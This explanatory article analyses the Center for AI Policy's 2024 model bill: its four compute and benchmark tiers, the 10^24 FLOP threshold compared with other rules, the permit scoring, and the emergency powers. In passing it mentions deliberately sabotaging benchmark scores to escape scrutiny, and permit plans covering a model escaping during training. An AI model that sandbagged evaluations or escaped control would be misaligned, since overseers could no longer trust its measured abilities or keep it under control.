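# The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill and its compute tiers

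## What did the 2024 bill propose, and how did it sort AI systems into tiers?

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA, or the 2024 bill) was a draft US federal law. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, wrote it and released it in the spring of 2024, without a sponsor in Congress. The draft divided AI systems into four tiers according to the danger they might pose. Developers of systems in the lowest tier would have had no new duties. Duties increased with the danger, and above a certain level developers would have needed the government's permission to train a system. The bill set the boundary between the two lowest tiers by the amount of computation used in training.

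### The group and its draft

CAIP announced itself in August 2023 with Thomas Larsen as its chief executive. Jason Green-Lowe, at first the legislative director, was executive director by the time the bill came out. The group told policymakers that it existed because of the risk of human extinction. It set out to turn ideas about AI policy into statutory text and take that text to congressional offices. Under Larsen it was already proposing a federal authority that would monitor hardware, license advanced systems and be able to shut down development in an emergency.

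The 2024 bill is model legislation, a complete draft law that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt or borrow from. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), a page about the 2025 successor bill, describes such a draft as "a template for legislators". On that page, CAIP offered to help any office that wanted to split off a small portion, and did not insist on being named in the result. An office could in principle have taken the tiers and dropped the agency, or the reverse.

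The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) first posted the bill's text on 11 March 2024. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presented the draft as the counterpart of "Line of Effort 4" in a plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had just finished a report for the State Department to review. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) dated the plan 26 February and stated that its views were their own, not the government's. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the plan would begin with interim safeguards such as export controls, then strengthen government capacity, then create a domestic legal regime under a new regulatory agency, and then an international one. Line of Effort 4 was the part that would formalize the safeguards. CAIP praised the 284-page plan without endorsing every suggestion in it. The bill's main ideas probably owed little to Gladstone, since CAIP had already been proposing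 much the same mechanisms under Larsen.

The public launch followed on 9 April 2024, and the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) listed the bill's parts. A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (the Administration), would regulate AI systems that posed potential risks. The president would appoint its head, the Administrator, with Senate confirmation. Developers of the more dangerous systems would need permits, and the Administration would track the high-performance hardware used to run those systems. Developers would be liable in civil court for harm, in many cases without the victim having to prove carelessness, and people who knowingly broke the rules could go to prison. The president would gain emergency powers to halt AI work, and employees who reported violations would be protected from retaliation.

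*RTFB* (thezvi, 2024), a blogger's section-by-section reading written shortly after the bill's release, is the best guide to the bill's clauses. It quotes the definitions of the first three tiers and summarizes most of the rest of the bill. This section relies on it for the wording of the tiers and the duties attached to them.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as a multiplication or an addition. The bill's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. A leading AI chip of 2024 that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would have needed about 79 years to perform that many operations, and a thousand such chips would have needed about a month.

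Nobody has to count the steps one by one. For a language model, a common rule of thumb gives a close estimate:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that developers split the training text into. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses two operations to process the token, multiplying the parameter by an input and adding the result to a running sum. It uses roughly four more to work out how the parameter should change. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, and for designs that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, only that fraction counts.

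Both numbers appeal to lawmakers because a developer knows them before training starts. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an Institute for Law & AI paper on how statutes might identify the most advanced systems, treats this as the main practical advantage of compute, since a developer can predict whether a rule will apply and a regulator can check the answer. Capabilities generally can't be measured until after training. The paper also notes a weakness, which is that compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk, so a definition based on compute can stop serving its purpose.

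### The four tiers

The bill defines each of the two lower tiers with a written description and a starting numerical threshold. The description concerns "major security risks", the bill's term for the large-scale harms it aims to prevent. The threshold determines a system's tier until the Administration changes it, which is why both definitions use the word "initially".

Tier 1, the low-concern tier, covers systems without "any capabilities that are likely to pose major security risks". Initially, a system belongs there if it used less than 10^24 FLOP "during its final training run". This wording excludes compute used in the many trial runs developers make before the final one. Thezvi understood the bill to place no requirements on Tier 1 developers, who would not have to register, run tests or get a permit.

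Tier 2, the medium-concern tier, covers systems with "a small chance of acquiring at least one capability" that could pose such a risk. The definition gives the example of a system that might turn out "somewhat more powerful or somewhat less well-controlled than expected" and so speed up the development of bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous artificial agents. The bill initially sets the threshold for Tier 2 at 10^24 FLOP in the final training run, which is also the upper limit for Tier 1. Systems that meet the criteria for a higher tier are excluded.

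Under the bill, crossing 10^24 FLOP did not by itself require a permit, because permits began at Tier 3. A developer in Tier 2 had to register a training plan before training, including the maximum compute, purpose and location, and then test the system every month.

Tier 3, the high-concern tier, covers systems with "at least one capability that could pose major security risks". It also covers systems that "pose important threats that are not yet fully understood" because their capabilities are "at or very near the frontier of AI development". A developer could fall under this frontier clause even if nobody had shown that its system could do anything dangerous.

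*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls criteria of this kind "epistemic elements" because they depend on what regulators know. Its precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act, which treats any chemical missing from a federal list as new and therefore restricts its manufacture. Membership in a tier defined this way changes over time. A system at the frontier in 2024 would fall behind within a year or two, and the frontier clause would then stop applying to it, although the danger clause still might. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what counts as near the frontier, and an agency needs a measurable proxy to do that.

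The bill identified high-concern systems using benchmarks, standard tests of an AI system's abilities that developers score as percentages. If a Tier 2 system reached 80 percent on any benchmark on the bill's list, it counted as high-concern, and its developer had to report the result and stop training. The developer then needed separate permits for hardware, training, holding the model's parameters and deployment. Thezvi does not name the listed benchmarks or quote a compute figure for Tier 3, so 80 percent is the only number in that account that marks the boundary.

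Sorting AI systems by test score gives developers a reason to do badly on purpose. To deter this, section 15 of CAIP's bill made it a misdemeanor to sabotage a benchmark score in order to escape scrutiny. Thezvi thought that too lenient and wanted a felony, since sabotaging a score amounts to lying on an application.

Combining a compute floor with a capability test partly answers the objection to each. Developers can tell from compute, before training, whether to register, and monthly tests then identify capabilities that they could not predict from compute alone. But those tests applied only above the floor of 10^24 FLOP, and the Tier 1 definition, as quoted, has no exception for systems that meet a higher tier's criteria. A smaller model with an unexpectedly high score would therefore have met both the compute limit for Tier 1 and the description of Tier 3, and the bill had no routine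 process for bringing it to the Administration's notice.

The requirements also depended on a system's purpose. Some systems that would otherwise need the full permit procedure could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples included self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Thezvi doubted that purpose was the right test, because a developer's stated purpose reveals little about what the underlying model can do. If a developer slightly adjusts a very capable general model for use in a recommendation engine, the fast-track form might be appropriate, or the developer might be using it to avoid the full procedure.

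The bill left the Administration to define Tier 4, the extremely high-concern tier, within 12 months of the law's passage and to write the requirements for deploying a Tier 4 system within 30 months. It required the Administration to consider whether a system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether mathematical proofs show that the system is robustly aligned (that it will reliably pursue the goals its makers intend), and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, to replicate on its own, or to accelerate science and engineering enough to threaten national security.

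Thezvi answered no to every item on that list, with some allowance for future methods of proof. Nobody in 2024 could offer such a proof for a large language model. A system that really had the three inabilities would hardly deserve the label "extremely high-concern", so its presence in the tier would suggest it had been misclassified. On this reading, which is persuasive, Tier 4 is in effect a ban on deployment until somebody invents much better safety techniques. The bill does not specify where the ban starts. The Administration could have set the threshold low enough to catch useful systems or high enough to catch nothing, and a legislator who voted for the bill would not have known which. Thezvi points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had left similar gaps in their own safety frameworks.

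The other thresholds could change as well. Each year by 1 September, the Administrator would review the Tier 3 thresholds and correct any that were inadequate. Thezvi objected that the bill should also require correcting thresholds that had become needlessly strict. The bill also seems to have given the Administrator wide freedom to update technical definitions, but the evidence for this is weaker because thezvi at first skipped the rulemaking sections and relied on a summary from Google's Gemini chatbot.

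### Where the models of the time would have landed

Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, shows how close the 10^24 FLOP line was to ordinary practice. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them. Meta trained its 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Six times 70 billion times 2 trillion is 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 16 percent under the line and puts the model in Tier 1. Training on another 400 billion tokens would have put it over the line.

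Llama 3 70B came out nine days after CAIP's launch. It has the same number of parameters, but Meta trained it on more text, about 15 trillion tokens, which raises the product to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That puts it in at least Tier 2, and in Tier 3 if it reached 80 percent on one of the listed benchmarks.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a paper critical of compute thresholds, collects estimates for other models and gives the same total for Llama 3 70B. The models sort as follows against the bill's starting number, with the calculated figure for Llama 2 70B added.

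| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Place under the 10^24 line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 2.5 × 10^23 | Tier 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | Tier 1 |
| Qwen-72B | 1.3 × 10^24 | Tier 2 or higher |
| Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | Tier 2 or higher |
| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | Tier 2 or higher |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Tier 2 or higher |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Tier 2 or higher |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Tier 2 or higher |

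Outsiders estimated the figures for the three proprietary models because the developers did not publish the numbers used in the formula. A twofold error would not move any of the three across the threshold, but it could move Qwen-72B.

Other rules of the period set higher compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 FLOP, which only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 exceed in the table. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which CAIP's bill would have required registration. No model in the table reaches the order's threshold, and according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), no developer had officially reported one that did as of July 2024.

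GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the bill appeared, shows how a benchmark score could move a system out of Tier 2. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects and that developers used widely in 2023 and 2024. If MMLU was on the bill's list, that score alone made GPT-4 a high-concern system. Even if it wasn't, GPT-4 would probably have qualified in April 2024 under the clause about systems at or very near the frontier.

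None of these models would have needed a permit, because the bill had a grandfather clause for existing systems. A company planning a new model on the scale of Llama 3 70B would have had to register the plan and test the system during training. If the company aimed to match or surpass GPT-4, it would also have been subject to permit requirements.

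## Why did CAIP draw the lines where it did, and do the reasons hold?

CAIP made its fullest argument for a numerical cutoff in August 2023, more than six months before it posted the 2024 bill, when it was defending different numbers. The group wanted a licensing law for what it called "frontier AI". When it announced itself on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI risk, critics immediately challenged its definition of the term, and Larsen answered them in the comments.

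### The 2023 criteria

A system would have counted as frontier AI if it met any one of several criteria. These included scoring 70 percent on MMLU and training on a trillion tokens. CAIP also had criteria for size and cost, but the exact figures are less certain. Larsen wrote of a "70B threshold", presumably 70 billion parameters, while a critic objected that many weak academic models had more than 80 billion. The same critic thought $10 million in training costs was a reasonable test, but that figure may have been CAIP's or the critic's own.

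When asked why the line fell at 70 percent, Larsen replied that the law needed a concrete definition and that the thresholds did not mark the point where models become dangerous. Probably no model at the time could cause a catastrophe. The line marked where the government would gain the power to refuse, and CAIP had "deliberately set [it] well before catastrophe" because developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

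The threshold's value came from Llama 2, then the best open-weight model, which scored 68.9 percent. Larsen saw little point in regulating weaker models, because anyone who wanted one could use Llama 2 instead. Somebody might plausibly develop a stronger model into something dangerous. Larsen also worried that if governments halted AI progress worldwide, developers would continue by improving the best open model available.

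The argument about legal authority supports setting a low threshold and keeping it low. But the argument from Llama 2 ties the threshold to the best open model, so the threshold has to rise whenever somebody releases a better one. Larsen accepted this, saying that CAIP could raise the threshold if newer open models came out before the law passed.

Llama 2 scored only 1.1 percentage points below the level that would have required a license, and commenters pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned versions (copies that other people had trained a little further) already scored above 70. One commenter noted that careful prompting and allowances for errors in the test had raised GPT-4's score to 89 percent, compared with the 86.4 percent OpenAI reported. The choice of method therefore changed the score by more than twice Llama 2's margin.

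The token criterion did worse. Critics listed Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, Qwen and StarCoder among recent models that had reached a trillion tokens. Developers train small open models on a lot of text because this improves them without making them more expensive to run. A model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens would have counted as frontier AI under the 2023 draft, even though training it takes about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP by the rule of thumb, one twenty-fourth of the 2024 bill's threshold.

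Another critic searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for "Llama-2" and found 3,276 entries. As this critic understood the proposal, the government would have had to review every one. A regulator facing thousands of harmless applications might scrutinize them all and become hated, or approve them all without real review. Larsen answered that the definition covered every model the agency would have authority over, that the agency would restrict far fewer, and that a fast-track exemption would deal with the clearly harmless ones. The exemption reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because hobbyists would still have to apply for it.

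CAIP made some concessions. In notes labeled as personal opinions, Larsen dropped the token criterion "for now", promised to exempt existing open models, and said CAIP planned to recommend tiers, the lower of which would require reporting but not a license. CAIP also stopped saying that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers, and said instead that they would currently regulate only a few labs "and people working with their models". Critics replied that the second group was enormous, since the most popular Llama 2 weights alone had more than 500,000 downloads.

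The 2024 bill kept the main concessions through its tiers and grandfather clause, and raised the benchmark threshold from 70 to 80 percent. In August 2023, one commenter had expected Llama models to pass 80 on MMLU within six months. Meta reported 82 for Llama 3 70B in April 2024, a little under eight months after the prediction.

### Where 10^24 came from

CAIP's launch release for the 2024 bill doesn't explain the choice of 10^24 FLOP, and thezvi's section-by-section review of the bill reports no reason for it. CAIP also issued an explainer with the bill, which may show how the figure was derived.

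The most likely explanation, inferred from the 2023 debate, is that CAIP may have chosen 10^24 because it is the first power of ten above Llama 2 70B's training compute. CAIP had also placed its MMLU line just above Llama 2's score. The evidence is weak, though, because legislators and regulators tend to choose powers of ten, and only 10^24 and 10^25 fall between Llama 2 and GPT-4.

If that was the reason, it was out of date when the bill appeared. Qwen-72B and Falcon-180B were already free to download, and training Falcon-180B had taken nearly four times the threshold. In July 2024, within four months of the launch, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B with open weights. It became the best free model, and its training had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 38 times a threshold that CAIP had perhaps meant to set just above such models. The remaining reason is Larsen's argument that the government should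 have the authority to examine models well before they become dangerous. That supports a low threshold, but it doesn't give a reason to choose 10^24 over 3 × 10^23 or 5 × 10^24.

Thezvi supported most of the bill's core ideas but thought the number was too low, partly because of timing. Thezvi expected that safety rules would someday have to be expensive to work, but not yet, and thought that imposing unnecessary costs early would backfire.

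### Higher lines elsewhere

Governments that set compute thresholds for the most advanced general-purpose models put them at least ten times higher than CAIP did. The US executive order also had a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but only for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it brings |
|---|---|---|
| CAIP's 2024 bill, Tier 2 | 10^24 | Registration before training, monthly tests |
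| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "high impact capabilities", with added duties |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with further duties for large developers |

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but its 10^26 threshold still appears in proposed legislation. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had already adopted the threshold, as Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) points out, and added a condition that the model cost more than $100 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same threshold in the Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft for Congress.

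A low compute threshold is easier to defend when crossing it triggers few duties. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes compute as a way to pick out models for closer scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations, and Tier 2 roughly fits that description. But Tier 2's duties, which included monthly tests and a halt at 80 percent, were heavier than the executive order's and began at a hundredth of the compute. On this comparison, thezvi's complaint about the number looks right.

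The bill and SB 53 also count training compute differently. SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, adds up the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The bill's definition, as thezvi quotes it, refers to the "final training run" and doesn't say whether, for a fine-tuned model, that means the original run or the fine-tuning. The difference matters most for the thousands of derivatives that critics worried about in 2023. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the bill's threshold. If only the fine-tuning counts, almost every derivative falls into Tier 1, however capable the original model. If the original run counts, every derivative of a large enough model falls into Tier 2 or higher.

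Other legislators addressed the problem explicitly. SB 1047 had a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), New York's RAISE Act also covered smaller models distilled from large ones, meaning trained on the large models' outputs. The version in that chart applied only to developers spending at least $100 million on compute.

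### What a fixed number misses

Training methods improve, so the same amount of arithmetic buys a more capable model each year. A commenter in the 2023 thread used this to argue that a threshold has to be low if it is to keep working. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP with the methods of 2023, and that efficiency doubles every year. After *t* years, a training run does the work of a larger run by the old methods:

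equivalent compute = actual compute × 2^*t*

Ten doublings of efficiency multiply it by 1,024, so a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2033 would achieve about as much as a run of 10^27 FLOP would have in 2023. A law that applied only from 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would miss the 2033 run.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are uncertain. The commenter assumed the 10^27 figure, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. The thousandfold gap would close in under seven years at eight months, and in about four to nearly 12 years across the range. The calculation also assumes that improvements help small training runs as much as large ones, which may not be true of every technique.

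If training efficiency doubles every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would do what took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at the bill's launch in 2024, roughly the total used to train Llama 3 70B. If it doubles every eight months, the figure rises to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, not far below GPT-4's estimated total. So a developer staying just under the Tier 1 limit could now probably build a model that CAIP in 2024 would have wanted the government to know about.

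Meanwhile, the training compute of ordinary models has passed CAIP's threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, has about 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop, and was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. That took over 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put it in at least Tier 2. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, ten times CAIP's threshold. A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time because it covers more and more models that nobody fears and misses increasingly capable ones below it.

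CAIP knew about the efficiency problem before it wrote 10^24 into the bill. In October 2023, it commented on a licensing framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. In that comment, Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), it insisted that thresholds adapt to better learning algorithms. It pointed to "effective compute", which the AI company Anthropic used to adjust raw FLOP for such gains. A year later, in Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), it supported computing power only as "an interim and evolving threshold". The 2024 bill still started from raw FLOP, probably because anyone can calculate it. Effective compute needs an agreed estimate of algorithmic progress, and the range from five to 14 months suggests how widely people could disagree.

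Commenters in 2023 had proposed ways around this. One proposal would have halved the threshold every year. That would keep pace with yearly doubling and let developers plan ahead, but it would cover still more small models. Another would have set the limits as a percentage of the best current system's performance. That would keep the law focused on the frontier but exempt every model behind it, including those that are dangerous in absolute terms. No fixed formula addresses both concerns, which is a fair argument for having an agency adjust the threshold.

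Jules Robins, who read the bill at thezvi's request, raised the problem of distributed training. A recent Google paper had described training a frontier model without gathering specialized chips in one place. Spreading a run across many sites doesn't change its FLOP total, so the legal threshold would still apply, but the government would find it much harder to notice a developer who failed to register. Thezvi expected distributed training to remain inefficient and hard to scale to dangerous models for some time, and thought that losing the ability to monitor compute would make every option worse.

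Robins also saw a gap around models built for narrow purposes. Somebody who wants to predict supply and demand very well may end up training a system that forecasts much of the world, and that system would have broad abilities whatever its label. A compute threshold doesn't depend on a model's stated purpose, but the bill's fast-track form made purpose matter again, and CAIP promoted this as an advantage. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, answered the charge that the bill would regulate weather forecasting by saying that it explicitly exempted such models. Thezvi doubted that a narrow purpose would get a developer much relief from the rules, but wanted somebody to watch the loophole.

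The case for using compute somewhere in the definition is still fairly strong. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments whose authors wrote in their own names, favors compute combined with other metrics over thresholds based on developer size. It calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and warns that a law without it may soon stop covering the systems legislators had in mind.

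### Easier to tighten than to loosen

The 2024 bill provided for updates, but as thezvi describes it, the yearly review due by 1 September covered only the thresholds for high-concern systems, not the 10^24 line between the two lowest tiers. The Administrator could presumably change that line through ordinary rulemaking, since the definition applied it only "initially".

Agencies normally change a binding definition by publishing a proposal and taking public comments. The Institute for Law & AI explains that Congress can alter that procedure, for instance by setting how often the agency must update the definition. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold and that the Act names algorithmic and hardware efficiency as grounds for doing so, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

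CAIP's bill was unusual in treating stricter and looser rules differently. Under section 6(i), which thezvi quotes, a court could not weaken or set aside a rule that made any definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI stricter, unless there was "clear and convincing evidence" that striking the rule down would not pose major security risks or that the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. That is a higher standard than the one in most civil cases, where a party need only show that its claim is more likely true than not.

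If the Administrator lowered the Tier 2 line to 10^23, a company that thought the new number arbitrary would have to prove, to that high standard, that restoring the old one was safe. A challenger would not face this special burden if the Administrator instead raised the line to 10^25. Thezvi's first instinct was that a judge would laugh at the clause, while Google's chatbot Gemini predicted that judges would respect it. Thezvi disliked the clause but thought it narrow enough to leave courts some real review.

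Congress can normally review a major new rule for 60 days before it takes effect and can strike it down by joint resolution. Two other clauses in the bill limited this power. The Administrator could skip the wait by finding that delay would worsen a major security risk. If Congress struck a rule down, the agency could reissue it after changing one material threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent, because the bill declared that such a rule was not "substantially the same". For example, if Congress had rejected a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the agency could have reissued the rule with a stricter threshold of 8 × 10^22. Thezvi called this provision "shenanigans" and wanted it removed.

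Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, criticized the imbalance as part of a wider attack on the bill in Reason, *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Chilson described a "one-way ratchet" that let the Administrator update rules but made it hard to "weaken or loosen" them. This is a fair description of section 6(i), and Green-Lowe did not answer it in a letter to the magazine that disputed several of Chilson's other claims. But Chilson overstated the bill's effect in saying that it tried to exempt the Administrator from the Congressional Review Act, since the text thezvi quotes leaves Congress's power to disapprove a rule in place.

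The argument for a ratchet is that if a given amount of compute becomes more dangerous every year, a regulator will need to tighten the threshold, and the companies with the most to lose will have the money to sue. But this assumes that the starting number is about right or too loose. CAIP's 2023 criteria proved too broad within days of publication, as Larsen admitted about the token criterion, and its 2024 threshold soon covered models that run on a laptop. An Administrator would probably have needed to raise the number first.

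## How could the government have stopped a training run?

Under the 2024 bill, a training run could have stopped because a test score got too high, because the Administration refused a permit, or because the government declared an emergency and ordered developers to stop. Officials would have had almost no discretion in the first case, more in the second, and a great deal in the third.

The government could stop a training run only if it knew the run existed, so the bill tracked high-performance AI hardware. According to Chilson's article in Reason, anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported a single covered chip without the required form would have committed a crime. Thezvi wanted the bill to specify which hardware counted.

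### The stop at 80 percent

A Tier 2 developer had to register the purpose, location and maximum compute of a planned run, who was training the system, any cloud service involved, and the system's final scores on the agency's chosen benchmarks. Thezvi found it strange to ask for scores before a run has started. The clause probably referred to forecast scores, since good forecasting also counted in developers' favor when they applied for permits.

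Under the bill, a developer would have had to stop training if its model scored 80 percent on one of the monthly tests, even if no official had made a finding.

Monthly tests could have come too late to stop some training runs, though. Ten thousand leading chips of 2024, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would have performed 10^24 FLOP in about three days and all of Llama 3 70B's training in about 18. A developer with that many chips could have finished such a model before the first test was due, so the test would have caught it only after training ended. A run the size of GPT-4's would have taken about 64 days on the same chips, which leaves time for two tests. Tying the tests to the amount of compute used, instead of holding them monthly, would have closed most of this gap.

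The penalty for ignoring a high score also looks weak. Thezvi lists using or improving a frontier model without a permit as a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year in prison plus fines. A developer who continued after scoring above 80 percent would presumably have committed that offense. Training after the agency rejected an application was a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Thezvi disliked that this gave developers who expected a rejection a reason not to apply.

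### Four permits

A high-concern system would have needed a separate permit at each of four stages. The third permit would have covered the model's weights (its trained parameters).

| Permit | What it covered | What the agency would score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specified collection of hardware | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with its features declared in advance | Predicted capabilities, compute budget, plans for surprises and escapes |
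| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | Knowledge of customers' identities, theft prevention, access limits, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | The final version, for a specified set of users | Alignment, traceability, control over later changes, ability to shut the system down, catastrophic risks |

Any substantial change would have required a new permit application. For training, that included adding features the original permit did not mention, and thezvi couldn't tell what counted as a feature. The Gemini chatbot speculated that a new button for clearing the chat history might count, while a gain in the model's efficiency, which matters more for safety, would not.

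The training application dealt most directly with stopping a run. A developer had to state the maximum capabilities it intended, explain why they were safe, and provide a theory predicting how capabilities would develop during training. It also had to set a compute budget and a schedule, and plan how it would detect and respond to departures from its predictions. The response could include halting the run completely and telling the government. The application also covered attempts at unauthorized access, the possibility that the model would escape during training, and who inside the company and the government would receive which information.

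Under the model bill, whether a training run that already had a permit had to stop depended more on whether the system exceeded its forecast than on how capable it was. A weaker system that outperformed its forecast might have to stop, even though a very capable one that developed as predicted could continue. Chilson's description in Reason, that the agency could halt research if a model "proves too competent", misses this distinction. If the agency made a halt plan a condition of the permit, knowingly violating the plan would have been a felony.

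The bill relied on the applicant's own forecast. In 2023, Larsen had defended CAIP's low thresholds partly by arguing that developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do. If that was right, few applicants could have offered a theory that deserved a high score, and an honest developer would often have had to halt training.

### Scoring and the panels

The bill listed what the agency should consider but let it decide how much each item counted and what score was enough. Besides the items specific to each permit, the agency would score a developer's insurance or other plans for covering risks, its plan for detecting and reporting incidents, its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. The agency could require outside audits, penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break in), compute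 limits, watermarks and mandatory insurance. If it left out a listed precaution, it had to explain why.

Thezvi thought the lists were a great start but the scoring was a mistake. A developer might spend a fortune preparing a system, collect as many points as it could, and still not know what would be enough to get a permit. Some items, such as preventing a model from escaping, make little sense as points that a developer can trade against others. A score for reputation also lets officials favor firms they like. Thezvi could imagine the agency using it to deny Elon Musk a permit or to keep newcomers out.

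There is a case for discretion, which thezvi also made. Companies can game fixed rules, and if a regulator can't consider whether a company is acting in bad faith, the rules have to be stricter for everybody. That justifies leaving some room for judgment, but not making basic security just one part of a points score. A short list of hard requirements, with discretion over everything else, would have answered much of the objection. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), its successor bill moved part of the judgment outside government by requiring independent auditors to confirm a system's safeguards before the agency issued a deployment permit.

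Three human officials called "AI Judges", chosen at random and helped by private technical evaluators, would review each application within 60 days. They could approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The bill allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet the deadline, and tried to help with faster hiring and, for many posts, salaries at 150 percent of base pay. It also barred anyone who had worked at a frontier lab in the past three years from senior positions, which would have excluded many of the people who knew most about the work.

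A developer that lost a permit decision could go to a standing appeals board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Thezvi thought this was backwards. Criminal defendants get appeals because the main error to avoid is convicting an innocent person, but here the main error to avoid is approving a dangerous system, and the bill gave the company several chances to win approval. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a developer without a permit couldn't lawfully train while its appeal was pending.

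Jules Robins had the opposite impression and praised the structure for leaning toward refusal. Robins pointed out that a second official, apparently the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, had legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough. Robins worried, however, that confidentiality rules could hinder that official.

### Open-weight models

Most of the deployment criteria assume that the developer keeps control of the model. The agency would ask how the developer planned to trace the system's use, keep it out of places without adequate AI safety laws, prevent later modifications from making it more dangerous, monitor it, and shut it down if necessary. A developer who has published the weights can do none of these things. Evidence of alignment wouldn't help much, since anyone can train the safeguards away. By thezvi's count, an open-weight model would fail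 five of the eight considerations.

Section 8(k) required the agency to weigh the benefits of open development fairly against the risk that a dangerous model might be impossible to withdraw, and barred automatic decisions. Thezvi laughed at this and argued that if a model is dangerous enough to be high-concern, no reasonable criteria could allow its developer to give the weights away, though publishing source code or data might still be acceptable.

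The permit for possessing weights would have caused a further problem because, on its face, everyone who downloaded a high-concern model would have needed one. The bill did not ban open releases of these models outright, but its scoring would have come close, and a legislator who cared about open models would have had reason to want this stated explicitly.

### Emergency powers

Section 16 let the president declare an emergency for up to a year over a national security risk related to AI. A longer emergency needed Congress's approval. As thezvi summarizes the section, the government could then freeze permits, order developers to halt frontier work or add safeguards, confiscate model weights, restrict the use of hardware, or impose a moratorium on the whole field. It could also take other measures, consistent with the rest of the law, that the Administrator considered necessary against "an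 imminent major security risk".

According to Chilson in Reason, the Administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software, post guards to remove people from facilities, and call on the FBI and federal marshals. Outside emergencies, Chilson writes, the agency could conduct raids and compel testimony, even for "proactive" investigations. Its employees could face prosecution if they willfully refused to perform their duties under the act.

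The bill made it a felony to ignore an emergency order without taking the steps within one's power to comply, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. It was also a felony to knowingly make a false statement on an application or fraudulently claim to intend safety precautions. Thezvi thought these sentences were probably acceptable because prosecutors would generally have to prove that the person knew about the violation or intended it. Thezvi conceded that an engineer who disregarded the conditions on a permit might not deserve a decade in prison, but thought that someone who trained a truly dangerous model in defiance of the rules might.

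The Center for AI Policy justified the powers with Green-Lowe's statement at the launch that the government "must be prepared to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency". Thezvi gave a longer defense, arguing that without emergency powers, a president who concluded that an AI system posed an imminent threat to national security or human survival would have to ask Congress for a law or act without clear authority. Thezvi believed that presidents could already shut down such a project in practice and that it was better to write the power into law, with elections as the democratic check. Thezvi hated emergency powers for the standard reason, that a government allowed to break ordinary rules in an emergency will find emergencies, but thought that using the same force under another name was worse.

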